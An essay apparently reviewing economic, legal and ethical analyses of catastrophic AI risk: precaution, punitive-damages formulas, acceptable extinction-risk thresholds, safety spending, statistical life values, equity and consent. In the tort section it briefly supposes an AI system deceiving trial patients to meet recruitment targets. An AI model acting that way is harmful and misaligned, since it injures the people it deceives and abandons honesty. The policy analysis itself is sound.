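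The legal claim made by Druzin and colleagues is open to dispute at several points, many of which they acknowledge. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach as shifting the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues want to shift that burden to AI developers and keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the potential harm. No developer fully understands a large model, so this would amount to a ban.

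Enforcement is another difficulty, because the European Court of Human Rights can't hear a case against the United States or China, where the strongest models come from. Druzin and colleagues also observe that AI is much harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because it is only code and the barriers to building it are falling. McGinnis gives a similar reason for thinking an international agreement won't work.

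### Which side Sunstein is on

Both sides draw on Cass Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. McGinnis cites its criticism that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. Druzin and colleagues reply that the same book supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", with a large margin of safety, for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate.

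Sunstein's *Averting Catastrophe* argues that officials may need the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, when they lack important information. But his 2024 essay shows how the rule can go wrong. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a new technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Officials following maximin would ban it, even though the possible loss is trivial compared with the possible gain.

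The philosopher John Rawls, whose defence of maximin Sunstein discusses, thought the rule made most sense when people cared little about what they gave up by following it. Sunstein doesn't think that is true of AI, because eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much is lost by avoiding it. Officials can often judge both roughly without probabilities. This approach favours precautions that give up little, but it doesn't settle whether to take those that give up a lot, such as a long pause, and Sunstein describes his conclusion as a "mildly desperate" request for help.

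Phillips-Robins rejects this starting point, arguing that officials have to choose and that any choice implies some view of the odds, so they might as well state it. He recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but wants officials to add written reasons because rare but enormous losses make the totals unreliable. Sunstein replies that his dogs' choices also imply probabilities, so officials' choices don't show that they know the odds.

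I think the disagreement matters less for AI than it seems to, since expert surveys at least suggest a range for the danger. The effect of a particular rule on that danger is much less certain, and neither maximin nor a stated probability of doom provides an estimate of it.

### Damages for a catastrophe that hasn't happened

Liability avoids the need to write detailed rules in advance. Under tort law, injured people can sue whoever caused the injury, and the prospect of paying makes companies more careful. But no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions, let alone everyone. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters, so ordinary liability gives developers too little reason for caution.

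His solution is to charge developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives some, who are then injured and sue. The developer evidently released a system it didn't fully control, and the result could have been much worse. The court would add punitive damages, on top of compensation, to cover the risk of the disaster that didn't happen.

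Weil gives the formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, calculated as of when the developer trained or released the system. C_P is the plaintiff's compensation, and C_T is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions halve such injuries, E_P is 1 if they also halve the risk and 0.2 if they cut it by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure over all the compensable harm.

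In Weil's example, the system carried a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction. Counting only Americans, at $3.4 quadrillion, N is $3.4 billion. Suppose the compensable harm is $40 million, of which $10 million comes from deception (with a measure of 1) and $30 million from ordinary software faults (0.2). The average is then 0.4. A deceived patient with a $1 million injury receives

$3.4 billion × 1/40 × 1/0.4 = $212.5 million

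in punitive damages, and someone with an equally costly injury from a software fault receives $42.5 million. Across all the plaintiffs, the awards add up to $3.4 billion.

A critic of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a forum post by Weil, worried that companies would learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil agrees that this could happen and cites it as a reason to put heavy weight on the link between an injury and the catastrophe.

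How courts measure C_T matters just as much. Weil defines it as expected harm, but he also suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm the system has actually done. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of causing $40 million in compensable harm and otherwise causes none. The expected harm is $8 million, so under the formula the developer pays five times N if an accident happens, which averages out to N. If courts use the actual $40 million as C_T, the developer pays only N after an accident, which on average covers a fifth of the risk. The developer could then halve its expected payment by halving the chance of a compensable accident, even if the chance of extinction stayed the same.

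### Can a court estimate the risk?

Weil would have experts identify specific routes to catastrophe, then test whether a model is capable of each one and how likely it would be to take it. Adding up the expected harm from each route gives a lower bound on N, since the experts may have missed some routes. Jurors would hear this evidence and choose a figure within the range a reasonable person could have reached before the accident.

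That range could be extremely wide. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 million and another at 1 in 100,000, their estimates differ by a factor of 100. The court could then value extinction at the $543.5 trillion in the Apollo Research report or at $80 quadrillion for everyone in the world, which adds another factor of about 150. N could therefore be anything from $54 million to $800 billion. Courts often hear conflicting experts, but the experts' estimates rarely differ this much, and a developer that can't predict its bill within a factor of thousands has little guidance on how much to spend on safety.

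Existing law would also block most of the payment. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that plaintiffs generally have to prove negligence and that current law greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of compensation. At nine times compensation, the $40 million of harm in the example would support at most $360 million in punitive damages, about a tenth of N. Weil wants strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, and more room for large awards.

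Even then, a company can't pay more than it has. Weil's plan also includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk by him (Harvard College, 2026). Insurers would have to estimate the risk before a model's release, and a developer that couldn't find cover would have to delay it. This makes the plan more like regulation, because someone has to set the required amount of cover for each level of capability.

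Other scholars would use liability only to fill gaps until regulators write rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues instead that liability addresses the central problem directly. Liability lets developers, who know their systems best, choose the precautions. But it depends on a smaller accident happening first, or on developers expecting one. A developer confident that its system will either work or kill everyone has no reason to fear a lawsuit. Even a developer that pays full damages may have had no right to impose the risk.

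## Which assumptions decide the answer

The calculations give different results even for the same risk. The table shows several of them for a one-time 5% chance of extinction, which matches the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

| Calculation | Question | Highest acceptable risk | Answer at a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth | Use AI at all? | 4.9% | No |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth, mortality halved | Use AI at all? | 29.0% | Yes |
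| Jones, near-logarithmic utility, 10% growth | Use AI at all? | 35.0% | Yes |
| Bostrom, lives of 1,400 years | Launch now or never? | 97% | Now |
| Bostrom, 20 extra years of life | Launch now or never? | 33% | Now |
| Bostrom, risk halves every year | When to launch? | 3.4% | Wait about 7 months |
| Jones's spending formula | How much to spend on safety? | none | 33% of GDP a year |

Only one case favors refusing AI, and the margin is very small. With γ = 2 and no gain in lifespan, using AI at a 5% risk gives expected welfare of 324.6, compared with 325 without AI. At a 4.8% risk, the same case would favor using it. Growiec and Prettner's cutoff of 0.28% would also mean refusing at a 5% risk, but the 16% cutoff that follows from a realistic value of life would not.

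The last row takes Jones's baseline and changes only the risk. Money can remove half of it, so the removable risk is 2.5% instead of 0.5%, and the number on the right of his equation rises fivefold, from 4.23 to 21.2:

e^(6.93s) = 21.2(1 − s)²

The two sides are equal, at about 9.6, when s is about 33%. Counting all ten years of costs instead of one lowers the 21.2 to 2.12 and the optimal level of spending to 8.3% of GDP, which is still about $2.6 trillion a year for the United States.

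### Whether, when and how much

Jones's cutoffs and Bostrom's simple test concern whether to have AI at all, and Bostrom's timing model concerns when to have it. The spending formula takes AI's arrival as given, so it has no cutoff beyond which AI should be stopped. Someone can therefore accept a 5% risk and still want to spend a great deal on reducing it, just as a patient who agrees to a dangerous operation would still pay for a better surgeon.

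Logarithmic utility leads to both a high tolerated risk and a high willingness to pay. In Jones's second model, a year of life today is worth 6 units of utility. Averaged over the discounted future, ordinary growth raises this to 7 and safe AI with 10% growth raises it to 11. Gambling on AI is worthwhile up to a risk of 1 − 7/11, or 36%. (The table's 35.0% is for γ = 1.01.)

Suppose AI is coming anyway, with a 5% risk of extinction. That risk lowers expected utility by 5% of 11, or 0.55 units. Giving up a share w of consumption every year lowers utility by −log(1 − w), which reaches 0.55 when w is 42%. The same person who would accept a 36% risk to get AI would therefore give up as much as 42% of their consumption to remove a 5% risk from it.

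With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units of utility, however rich people already are. Fast growth brings many doublings, so people would accept a large risk to get it. They would also give up a lot of consumption to protect that future, since losing 42% of consumption lowers utility by less than one doubling raises it. Growiec and Prettner assume 30% growth and a higher value of life, so they get higher figures for both the risk people would accept and the consumption they would give up. In their logarithmic case, people would accept a 45% risk. By their formula, people would pay 65% of consumption to remove a 5% risk, and they report 87.5% for a 10% risk.

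### How far each assumption moves the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The cutoffs come from Jones's second model, and the spending figures come from his formula with every year's costs included. Unless otherwise noted, γ is 2 and the risk is 5%.

| Assumption | Change | Highest acceptable risk | Best safety spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | γ rises from about 1 to 3 | 35% → 1.9% | 9.4 → 7.5 |
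| Longer lives | AI doubles life expectancy | 4.9% → 29% | 8.3 → 15.8 |
| No-AI baseline | Medicine doubles life expectancy without AI | 29% → 4.3% | not in the formula |
| Future people | They count for more | 7.1% → 3.1%, or 30% → 91% with longer lives | 8.3 → 22 |
| Effectiveness of spending | A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, not 20% | not in the model | 0 → 8.7 |
| Probability | Risk rises from 1% to 16.2% | no change | 0 → 21 |

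(In the row on longer lives, the spending figure assumes that the value of a person's remaining life doubles. In the row on future people, the cutoffs are for infinite consumption with less discounting, and the spending figure adds one future generation.)

The curvature of utility (γ) has the largest effect on the decision to use AI, changing the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk 18-fold, followed by longer lives. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence (2025)* summarises Jones as finding that explosive growth outweighs extinction risk only if utility is close to logarithmic or people expect to live much longer. That is about right for a 5% risk, but growth alone is enough to justify a 2% risk when γ = 2. Longer lives also make curvature less important. If AI halves mortality, raising γ from about 1 to 3 lowers the cutoff only from 57% to 26.5%, so a 5% risk is acceptable across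 that range.

The no-AI baseline matters as much as longer lives do, because the benefit of AI includes only the years of life that people wouldn't have gained without it. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality anyway, the 29% cutoff falls to 4.3%, and the answer at a 5% risk changes from yes to no. Economic growth without AI has a smaller effect. With γ = 2 and no change in lifespan, the cutoff is 12% if the economy would otherwise stagnate and 4.9% if it would grow by 2% a year.

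Future people come fourth. Their effect is smaller and can go either way, depending on whether AI lengthens their lives.

The order is nearly reversed for safety spending. Curvature hardly matters there because Jones fixes the value of life separately, so curvature affects only how painful large payments are. The effectiveness of the spending ranks first because its 20% to 80% range is a guess, whereas experts have been surveyed about the probability, which moves the result further in the table. If spending a year's GDP would remove less than 28% of the removable risk, optimal spending under the formula is zero. The pace of safety work also matters most in Bostrom's timing model, where it can move the acceptable risk at launch from 69% to 3.4%.

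The probability of doom often doesn't change the decision to use AI, even though it gets most of the public attention. A person who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 16% should both go ahead under any of the cutoffs near 30%. They should decide differently only if γ is about 2 or 3 and AI doesn't extend life. But they should support very different safety budgets.

Curvature has the weakest evidence relative to its importance. Economists mostly estimate γ from how people save, work and take financial risks. Growiec and Prettner warn that a person's wish to smooth consumption over time may be a poor guide to humanity's willingness to risk extinction, and call this "uncharted territory". Whether the cutoff is 35% or 2% therefore depends on applying evidence about ordinary choices to an unprecedented gamble.

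### Whether extinction is only the sum of individual deaths

Jones acknowledges that his model treats the certain death of 10% of the population the same as a 10% chance that everyone dies. The expected number of deaths is 800 million in both cases, but only the first guarantees that more than 7 billion people survive to rebuild.

One can model a stronger aversion to extinction by treating it as k times as bad as the loss of everyone's welfare, which divides the cutoff by k. At a 5% risk, the answer changes from yes to no once k exceeds 5.8 for Jones's 29% cutoff, 7 for his 35% cutoff, and about 19 for Bostrom's 97% cutoff. Someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad as the sum of the deaths would still accept a 5% risk in all three cases, but someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad would accept it in none.

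Growiec and Prettner cite the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argue that natural selection should make people fear shared risks more than individual risks of the same size. If a tenth of a population dies in each generation, the survivors can replace them by having more children. If each generation instead faces a 10% chance that everybody dies, the chance of lasting 50 generations is about 0.5%. This might explain some extra aversion to extinction, but it can't be used to work out how large k should be.

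Evidence about people's preferences is less favourable to the idea. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) reviewed studies of how people choose between concentrated and spread-out losses of life, and found more evidence against an aversion to catastrophes than for it. Most of these studies concern accidents that kill some people and leave society intact, so they are only weak evidence about extinction. The survey mentioned in the debate over Bostrom's paper did cover extinction, and the answers to its simplest question are also evidence against such an aversion.

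Growiec and Prettner suggest that a higher discount rate can represent extra aversion to extinction, but this doesn't work for an immediate risk. In their results for γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% increases the acceptable risk from 0.22% to 0.28%, so a society more averse to extinction would accept a higher risk of it. Dividing the cutoff by k avoids this problem.

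A higher discount rate makes sense for a continuing danger that nobody can remove. With a 1% yearly chance of extinction, someone who otherwise discounts at 3% should discount future benefits at 4%. *The Paradox of Doom (2025)* argues that acknowledging extinction risk can therefore reduce the incentive to prevent it, because people care less about a future they don't expect to see. But when spending can remove the danger, a larger danger also means the spending saves more lives.

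### Whether an average probability is enough

Suppose the risk from AI is equally likely to be zero or 10%. For a single, final decision about whether to use AI, this is equivalent to a known risk of 5%, because expected welfare falls linearly as the risk rises. In such a decision, uncertainty about the risk, including disagreement among experts, is no reason for extra caution.

The average risk is no longer enough to settle the decision if people can learn more before deciding. With γ = 2 and no gain in lifespan, a 5% risk is slightly too high to justify using AI. But suppose the 5% is an average of two equally likely risks, zero and 10%, and a perfect test could reveal which is true. Society could then use AI only if the risk was zero. Expected welfare would rise from 325 to 333, which is half the gain from AI that was certain to be safe.

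It also conceals how bad the outcomes could be. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change (Weitzman 2009)* examines this problem for climate change. When people don't know the basic parameters of the system they depend on, extreme outcomes remain more likely than under a bell curve, even after people learn from the evidence using Bayes' rule. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Under some conditions, it makes the expected value of an extra dollar in the future infinite, which implies that people should give up almost everything today to protect the future. The economist Martin Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

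For example, with γ = 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its present level. Suppose the chance of such a fall is 1 in 1,000, and each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely. The first fall adds 100/1,000, or 0.1, to the expected value of a dollar. The next adds 10,000/10,000, or 1, and the one after that adds 10. The total grows without limit because each further fall, though less likely, adds ten times as much as the one before.

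Weitzman got a finite answer by setting a floor under consumption, based on something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. The result depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows how to estimate.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions, and that it implies society should pay an unlimited amount to avoid a tiny chance of losing all consumption. Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued that it makes little sense for the value of a dollar to rise without limit. If that value is limited, the infinite result disappears, and a distribution with thinner tails can sometimes justify more spending than one with fat tails. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular theorem.

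The AI models avoid the infinite result for extinction by setting the utility of death at zero, but they don't avoid it for disasters that people survive in poverty. With γ = 2, Jones's utility is 7 − 1/c, which is negative when consumption is below a seventh of today's American level, or about $5,700 a year. At a fiftieth, roughly the level he gives for the poorest countries, it is −43. Taken literally, the formula implies that people there would be far better off dead, which is absurd and supports Pindyck's case for a limit.

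But a limit on how bad life can be can be set below zero. Permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI might be worse than death, and a model with only prosperity and extinction leaves it out. For AI, the useful part of Weitzman's argument is therefore that modellers need to consider how bad survivable outcomes could be, as well as how likely extinction is.

### Why catastrophes can't be priced one at a time

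Society also faces pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, and pays for all its precautions out of the same income. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a separate cost-benefit test for each danger can therefore give the wrong answer.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption, and γ is 2. People would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent either one, but only 60% to prevent both. If preventing each costs 35%, either project is worth doing alone, but doing both is worse than doing just one. Welfare is −5 if people prevent neither, −4.62 if they prevent one and −4.73 if they prevent both. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so the second payment reduces their welfare more.

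The same thing can happen with extinction. If there are two independent 10% risks, γ = 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and there is no growth, people would pay 38% of consumption to remove either risk alone but only 53% to remove both. If removing each risk costs 30% of remaining consumption, the best choice is to remove one and leave the other in place.

Martin and Pindyck summarise their rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". If people would give up half their consumption to prevent one catastrophe and society decides to prevent it, then with γ = 2 a second project has to be worth at least twice its cost, both measured in utility. They apply the rule to seven dangers: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. For those that kill people, they use the value of a statistical life to convert deaths into an equivalent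 loss of consumption. On their rough numbers, each of the seven is worth preventing on its own, but with γ = 2 society should prevent all except climate change and earthquakes. With γ = 4, it should prevent a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

AI isn't on their list, and adding it would matter only if safety were very expensive. Shulman and Thornley's prevention programme costs about 0.1% of GDP a year, too little to make other precautions noticeably harder to afford. Spending 8% or 33% of GDP on AI safety would make them noticeably harder to afford, and Jones's formula doesn't include the pandemic defences or medical care that people might give up to pay for it.

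Other dangers also change what AI safety is worth. In Martin and Pindyck's example, willingness to pay to prevent one catastrophe rises from 33% to 40% when people also face a second, because the second would make them poorer and an extra dollar more valuable to them. A danger that could kill everyone lowers the value of AI safety instead. If there is a 10% chance that something else wipes out humanity first, AI safety saves 10% fewer lives in expectation.

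## How the accounting treats rich and poor, old and young

Most of the calculations so far are about an average person. Jones assumes that everyone consumes the same amount and shares equally in AI's growth. Bostrom's life-expectancy test counts a year of life the same for everyone, whatever their income. Totals that use the value of a statistical life (VSL), however, give more weight to the deaths of richer people, because richer people will pay more for safety.

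### How income changes the price of a life

Most VSL studies come from fairly rich countries. For the rest, analysts usually start from the American figure and scale it:

VSL = US VSL × (local income ÷ US income)^E

The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1 and the American VSL is $10 million, a life in a country with a tenth of US income counts for $1 million. With an elasticity of 0.55, it counts for $2.8 million. Masterman and Viscusi's *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* estimates the elasticity at about 0.55 in richer countries and 1 in poorer ones. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* calls income perhaps the most important determinant of the VSL and recommends adjusting for it.

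*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) puts the average value at $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income countries. Values for individual countries range from $45,000 to $18.3 million.

Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, apply an income elasticity of 1 to 182 countries on behalf of the World Health Organization. Each country's VSL is therefore 156 times its national income per head. The world average is $3.76 million, after adjusting for the lower prices in poorer countries, and the American value is $13.4 million. If everyone died, the 4% of people who live in the United States would account for about 15% of the total loss.

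### One value or many

The usual defence of varying the VSL is that doing so respects people's own choices between income and safety. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) treats the VSL as a measure of those choices. Suppose a country with a VSL of $1 million considers a safety rule that costs its citizens $3 million for each death it prevents. The rule passes at the American value, but the citizens would rather spend the money on things such as food or schooling.

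This defence works only if the people who pay are also the people who become safer. Suppose a company can run a dangerous AI experiment either in the United States or in a country where incomes are a tenth as high. Moving the experiment to the poorer country lowers its official cost by $9 million per expected death, although the expected number of deaths is the same. The lower value reflects what people there can afford to pay for safety, but nobody is asking them to pay. When one group imposes a risk on another, a uniform value is much easier to justify. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Equity, Transferability and Global Application* (2026) lists three challenges in moving values between countries, including how to decide when adjustment creates inequity.

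Advanced AI is mostly a case of some people imposing a risk on others, since a few companies in rich countries would be exposing the whole world to it. A poor country has good reason to use its own VSL when deciding what to spend on its own protection, but those companies and their governments have little reason to use that country's VSL.

### Weighting dollars by who receives them

A uniform value of life still leaves a problem on the cost side, because a dollar of cost counts the same whoever pays it. Distributional weights correct this by counting a dollar for more when it goes to, or comes from, a poorer person. The standard weight follows from the curvature of utility:

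weight = (average income ÷ own income)^γ

With γ = 2, a dollar counts four times as much for someone with half the average income as for someone with the average income. British government guidance includes such weights, as did the American guidance that the White House rescinded in 2025.

Weights can also cancel the income adjustment to the VSL. If γ = 1 and the US average is the reference point, a dollar in the country with a tenth of US income has a weight of 10, so a life there with a VSL of $1 million counts for $10 million, the same as an American one. If γ = 2, the weight is 100 and the life counts for $100 million, ten times as much as an American one. Hardly anyone would defend that result, which arises because the scaled VSL and the weight come from incompatible assumptions about how well-being depends on income.

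In *From Benefit-Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson (2024) give an invented example in which weights reverse a decision. A policy in a low-income country of 30 million people saves 300 young lives, 60 in each fifth of the income distribution. It costs $100 million, split equally at about $3.30 per person. The VSL is proportional to income, so saving 60 lives in the richest fifth counts as a far larger benefit than saving 60 in the poorest.

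| Income group | Net benefit | Weight | Weighted net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | −$8.9 million | 3.4 | −$30.3 million |
| Second fifth | −$2.0 million | 1.6 | −$3.2 million |
| Middle fifth | $4.9 million | 1.0 | $4.9 million |
| Fourth fifth | $15.4 million | 0.6 | $9.2 million |
| Richest fifth | $58.5 million | 0.2 | $11.7 million |
| Total | $67.9 million | | −$7.7 million |

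With less rounding, the total is $67.8 million on the ordinary test, which the policy passes easily, and −$8.9 million on the weighted test, which it fails. If people instead pay in proportion to their incomes, the weighted total is $51 million and the policy passes both tests. A proposal to spend 1% of GDP on AI safety therefore needs to specify whose taxes would pay for it.

These weights are a shortcut for a more thorough method, which the legal scholar Matthew Adler has done much to develop. Analysts first measure each person's well-being on a common scale that reflects factors such as income, health and length of life. They then combine everyone's well-being using a social welfare function. A utilitarian function adds it up. A prioritarian function gives extra weight to gains in well-being for people who are worse off, on top of counting how much more a dollar helps them. Ferranna and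 colleagues think analysts should report results for several functions and let policymakers choose, because the choice is ethical. They also cite surveys in which people's views about fairness often don't fit the prioritarian formula.

For AI, the full function is better than weights, which are accurate only for small changes in well-being. Extinction or a tripling of income would be a large change.

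### Rich and poor facing the same gamble

Jones points out that rich and poor people would judge the gamble on AI very differently. With γ = 2 and average American consumption set to 1, he values a year of life for someone with consumption c at v(c) = 7c − 1 years of that person's consumption. Starting to use AI is worthwhile only if v(c) is below g/δ, growth divided by the yearly risk. The table assumes 10% growth and an average consumption of $40,000.

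| Consumption | v(c) | Value of a year of life | Yearly risk of 1% (g/δ = 10) | Yearly risk of 2% (g/δ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 2.5 | $50,000 | Accepts, for 11.5 years | Accepts, for 5.4 years |
| Average | 6 | $240,000 | Accepts, for 4.5 years | Refuses |
| Twice the average | 13 | $1.04 million | Refuses | Refuses |

At the lower risk, the poorest of the three would accept a total extinction risk of 11%, the average person 4%, and the richest none. A calculation for the average person alone does not show this disagreement.

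But the VSL evidence doesn't support the pattern. Jones's formula implies an income elasticity of about 2.2 at average consumption, far above the estimates of 0.55 to 1. If the elasticity is 1, v(c) is 6 for everybody, so all three people accept the lower risk and refuse the higher one. If it is 0.55, v(c) is 8.2 for the poorest, 6 for the average person and 4.4 for the richest, and only the richest would accept a 2% yearly risk. These estimates come from comparing countries, so they may not hold between rich and poor people in one country. They are also based on small trade-offs, whereas AI might change incomes enormously. Still, they are a good reason to doubt any confident claim that the poor would want to take the risk.

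The table also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at 10% a year. At a 1% yearly risk, the poorest person should accept only if their consumption grows by more than 2.5% a year. If the economy grows by 10% but their share shrinks so fast that they gain only 2%, they should refuse too.

### Who receives the gains

Wolfers expects the gains to be very unequal. In his post of September 28, 2026, he argues that if the market is left alone, most of them will go to whoever owns the scarce inputs, which could be a few people or, under a monopoly, just one. He writes that "a market creates an equilibrium, not a moral judgement," and he dislikes the prospect of a few very rich Americans while most people barely get by. But he says his PhD gives him no special authority on how to share the wealth.

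His forecast is broad, but a small example shows how much it could matter. Suppose half of people consume half the American average and the other half consume twice the average, and that AI would triple total consumption but carry a single, immediate risk of extinction. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the American average, so the poor start at 5 and the rich at 6.5. If everyone's consumption triples, average utility rises from 5.75 to 6.58, and a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 1 − 5.75/6.58, or 12.7%. If the rich receive the whole gain, average utility rises only to 5.93 and the cutoff is 3.0%.

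| Method | Cutoff if everyone's consumption triples | Cutoff if the rich receive the whole gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average consumption only | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Utilitarian | 12.7% | 3.0% |
| Strongly prioritarian | 14.0% | 2.3% |
| The poor, judging for themselves | 21.1% | 0% |
| The rich, judging for themselves | 4.9% | 5.2% |

(The prioritarian row scores each person's expected utility U as −1/U, so a gain counts for more when U is low.)

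At a 5% risk, the gamble is worth taking in both cases under a model that uses average consumption. Under the utilitarian and prioritarian functions, it is not worth taking if the rich receive everything. The results from these two functions are much closer to each other than to those from the average-consumption model.

Even the unequal version would pass the potential compensation test at a 5% risk. A 15% rise in consumption would compensate the poor for the danger. Paying for it would take about 1.5% of the gains of the rich, who would still come out slightly ahead. The test requires only that this payment be possible. If the rich actually made it, the gamble would pass the utilitarian test as well, so a fairly small transfer can change that test's result. But many of the poor live in countries that can't tax the AI companies, so the transfer would need an international agreement.

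### Whether priority for the worse off means hurrying

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours launching superintelligence earlier, because people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Those who are old or seriously ill are also less able to wait for the odds to improve. He says that poor people have fewer years left on average, which answers the objection that poor countries could wait longer because their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and he says this outweighs the difference in age.

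All of this assumes that the worse off would share in the benefits. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, and that people directly involved in a successful launch might profit disproportionately, but he does not examine these questions in his paper.

Giving priority to the worse off can reverse his conclusion when only some people gain. Suppose only the richest tenth of people receive the treatment that extends life to 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same as if everyone had a 10% chance of receiving it, so any risk below 77% again passes his simple test, although nine people in ten can only lose. A prioritarian who scores life expectancy L as −1/L would accept a risk of at most 10%. If everyone receives the treatment, both methods give the same 97% cutoff as before.

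Medicine may spread more widely than profits, since many drugs are cheap to make once discovered. But new treatments take time to reach people around the world, which Bostrom gives as a reason why AI short of superintelligence probably won't cut death rates quickly. Old and sick people in poor countries, who in his argument have the strongest interest in an early launch, are also among those most likely to die before a treatment reaches them.

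### Whether the old or the young are worse off

A prioritarian also has to decide how age affects who is worse off. Bostrom considers four ways of doing so:

| What makes a person worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|
| Having fewer years left | Earlier |
| Having lived fewer years so far | Pulls towards later |
| Having a shorter life in total | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
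| Dying before about 70, the "full cup" view | Significantly later |

He rejects the second measure, the time a person has already lived, with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less time. The two have the same expected total length of life, which is the third measure. On that measure, young people in rich countries are mostly better off than their elders, because they can expect decades of medical progress.

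On the "full cup" view, years beyond about 70 add little value, so a 1,400-year life is worth only slightly more than a 70-year one. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before turning 70, and a successful launch raises that to 39.4. If quality of life stays the same, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 37/39.4, or about 6%, compared with 97% in the simple test. On this view, people over 70 would lose almost nothing of value by dying, so the expected loss from an early launch falls mainly on the young.

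Bostrom thinks people who hold this view mistake the miseries of old age for a lack of value in living longer. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that life can remain valuable well past 70, even in poor health, but little evidence about whether the 700th year would be worth as much as the 30th. Most of the gain in his calculation comes from such distant years.

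Ferranna and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Bostrom about age. Their prioritarian weights generally favour the young, because a young person has not yet survived the dangers that an older person has. They assume that death rates at each age stay the same, but acknowledge that expected medical progress would reduce the priority for the young. Their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore partly about how much medicine will improve without superintelligence.

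Their weights favour the young much more when they judge lives by how those lives turn out rather than by what people could expect beforehand. For a middle-income person in a rich country, preventing a death in childhood then gets a weight of 5.7, and preventing one in old age gets 0.5. Most of the people who died during a delay would be old, whereas extinction would kill every child alive, so a prioritarian who judges lives this way has a strong reason to wait for more safety, even if everyone would share the benefits of a successful launch.

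## Rights and consent to imposed risk

Cost-benefit analysis treats a risk of death as a cost that a large enough benefit can outweigh, no matter who receives the benefit. People who face the risk may object that nobody had the right to endanger them, however large the benefit. This objection arises for AI because a few companies create the risk and about eight billion people bear it, almost none of whom agreed to it.

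### What the prices assume

Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) are based largely on risks that people chose to take. A roofer might accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying for $1,000 a year, and can quit. People exposed to AI risk get no such payment and can't escape the risk. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that even wages are poor evidence of what many workers' lives are worth to them, because these workers take dangerous jobs to support their families and have few alternatives.

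In their 2004 book *Priceless*, the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling reject pricing lives altogether, pointing out that nobody can buy the right to kill a person at the official price. Shi-Ling Hsu, reviewing the book, accuses them of moral absolutism. The charge is fair when a government is dividing a limited safety budget, because it has to compare lives with money somehow. But a company doesn't gain the right to endanger strangers by paying the price a government uses to choose between guard rails and ambulances.

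A different problem with the potential compensation test is that the dead can't receive compensation, and after extinction nobody is left to pay it. Endörfer, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, expects compensation for harm to be central to any compromise between banning useful but risky activities and allowing them, but that compromise isn't available for extinction.

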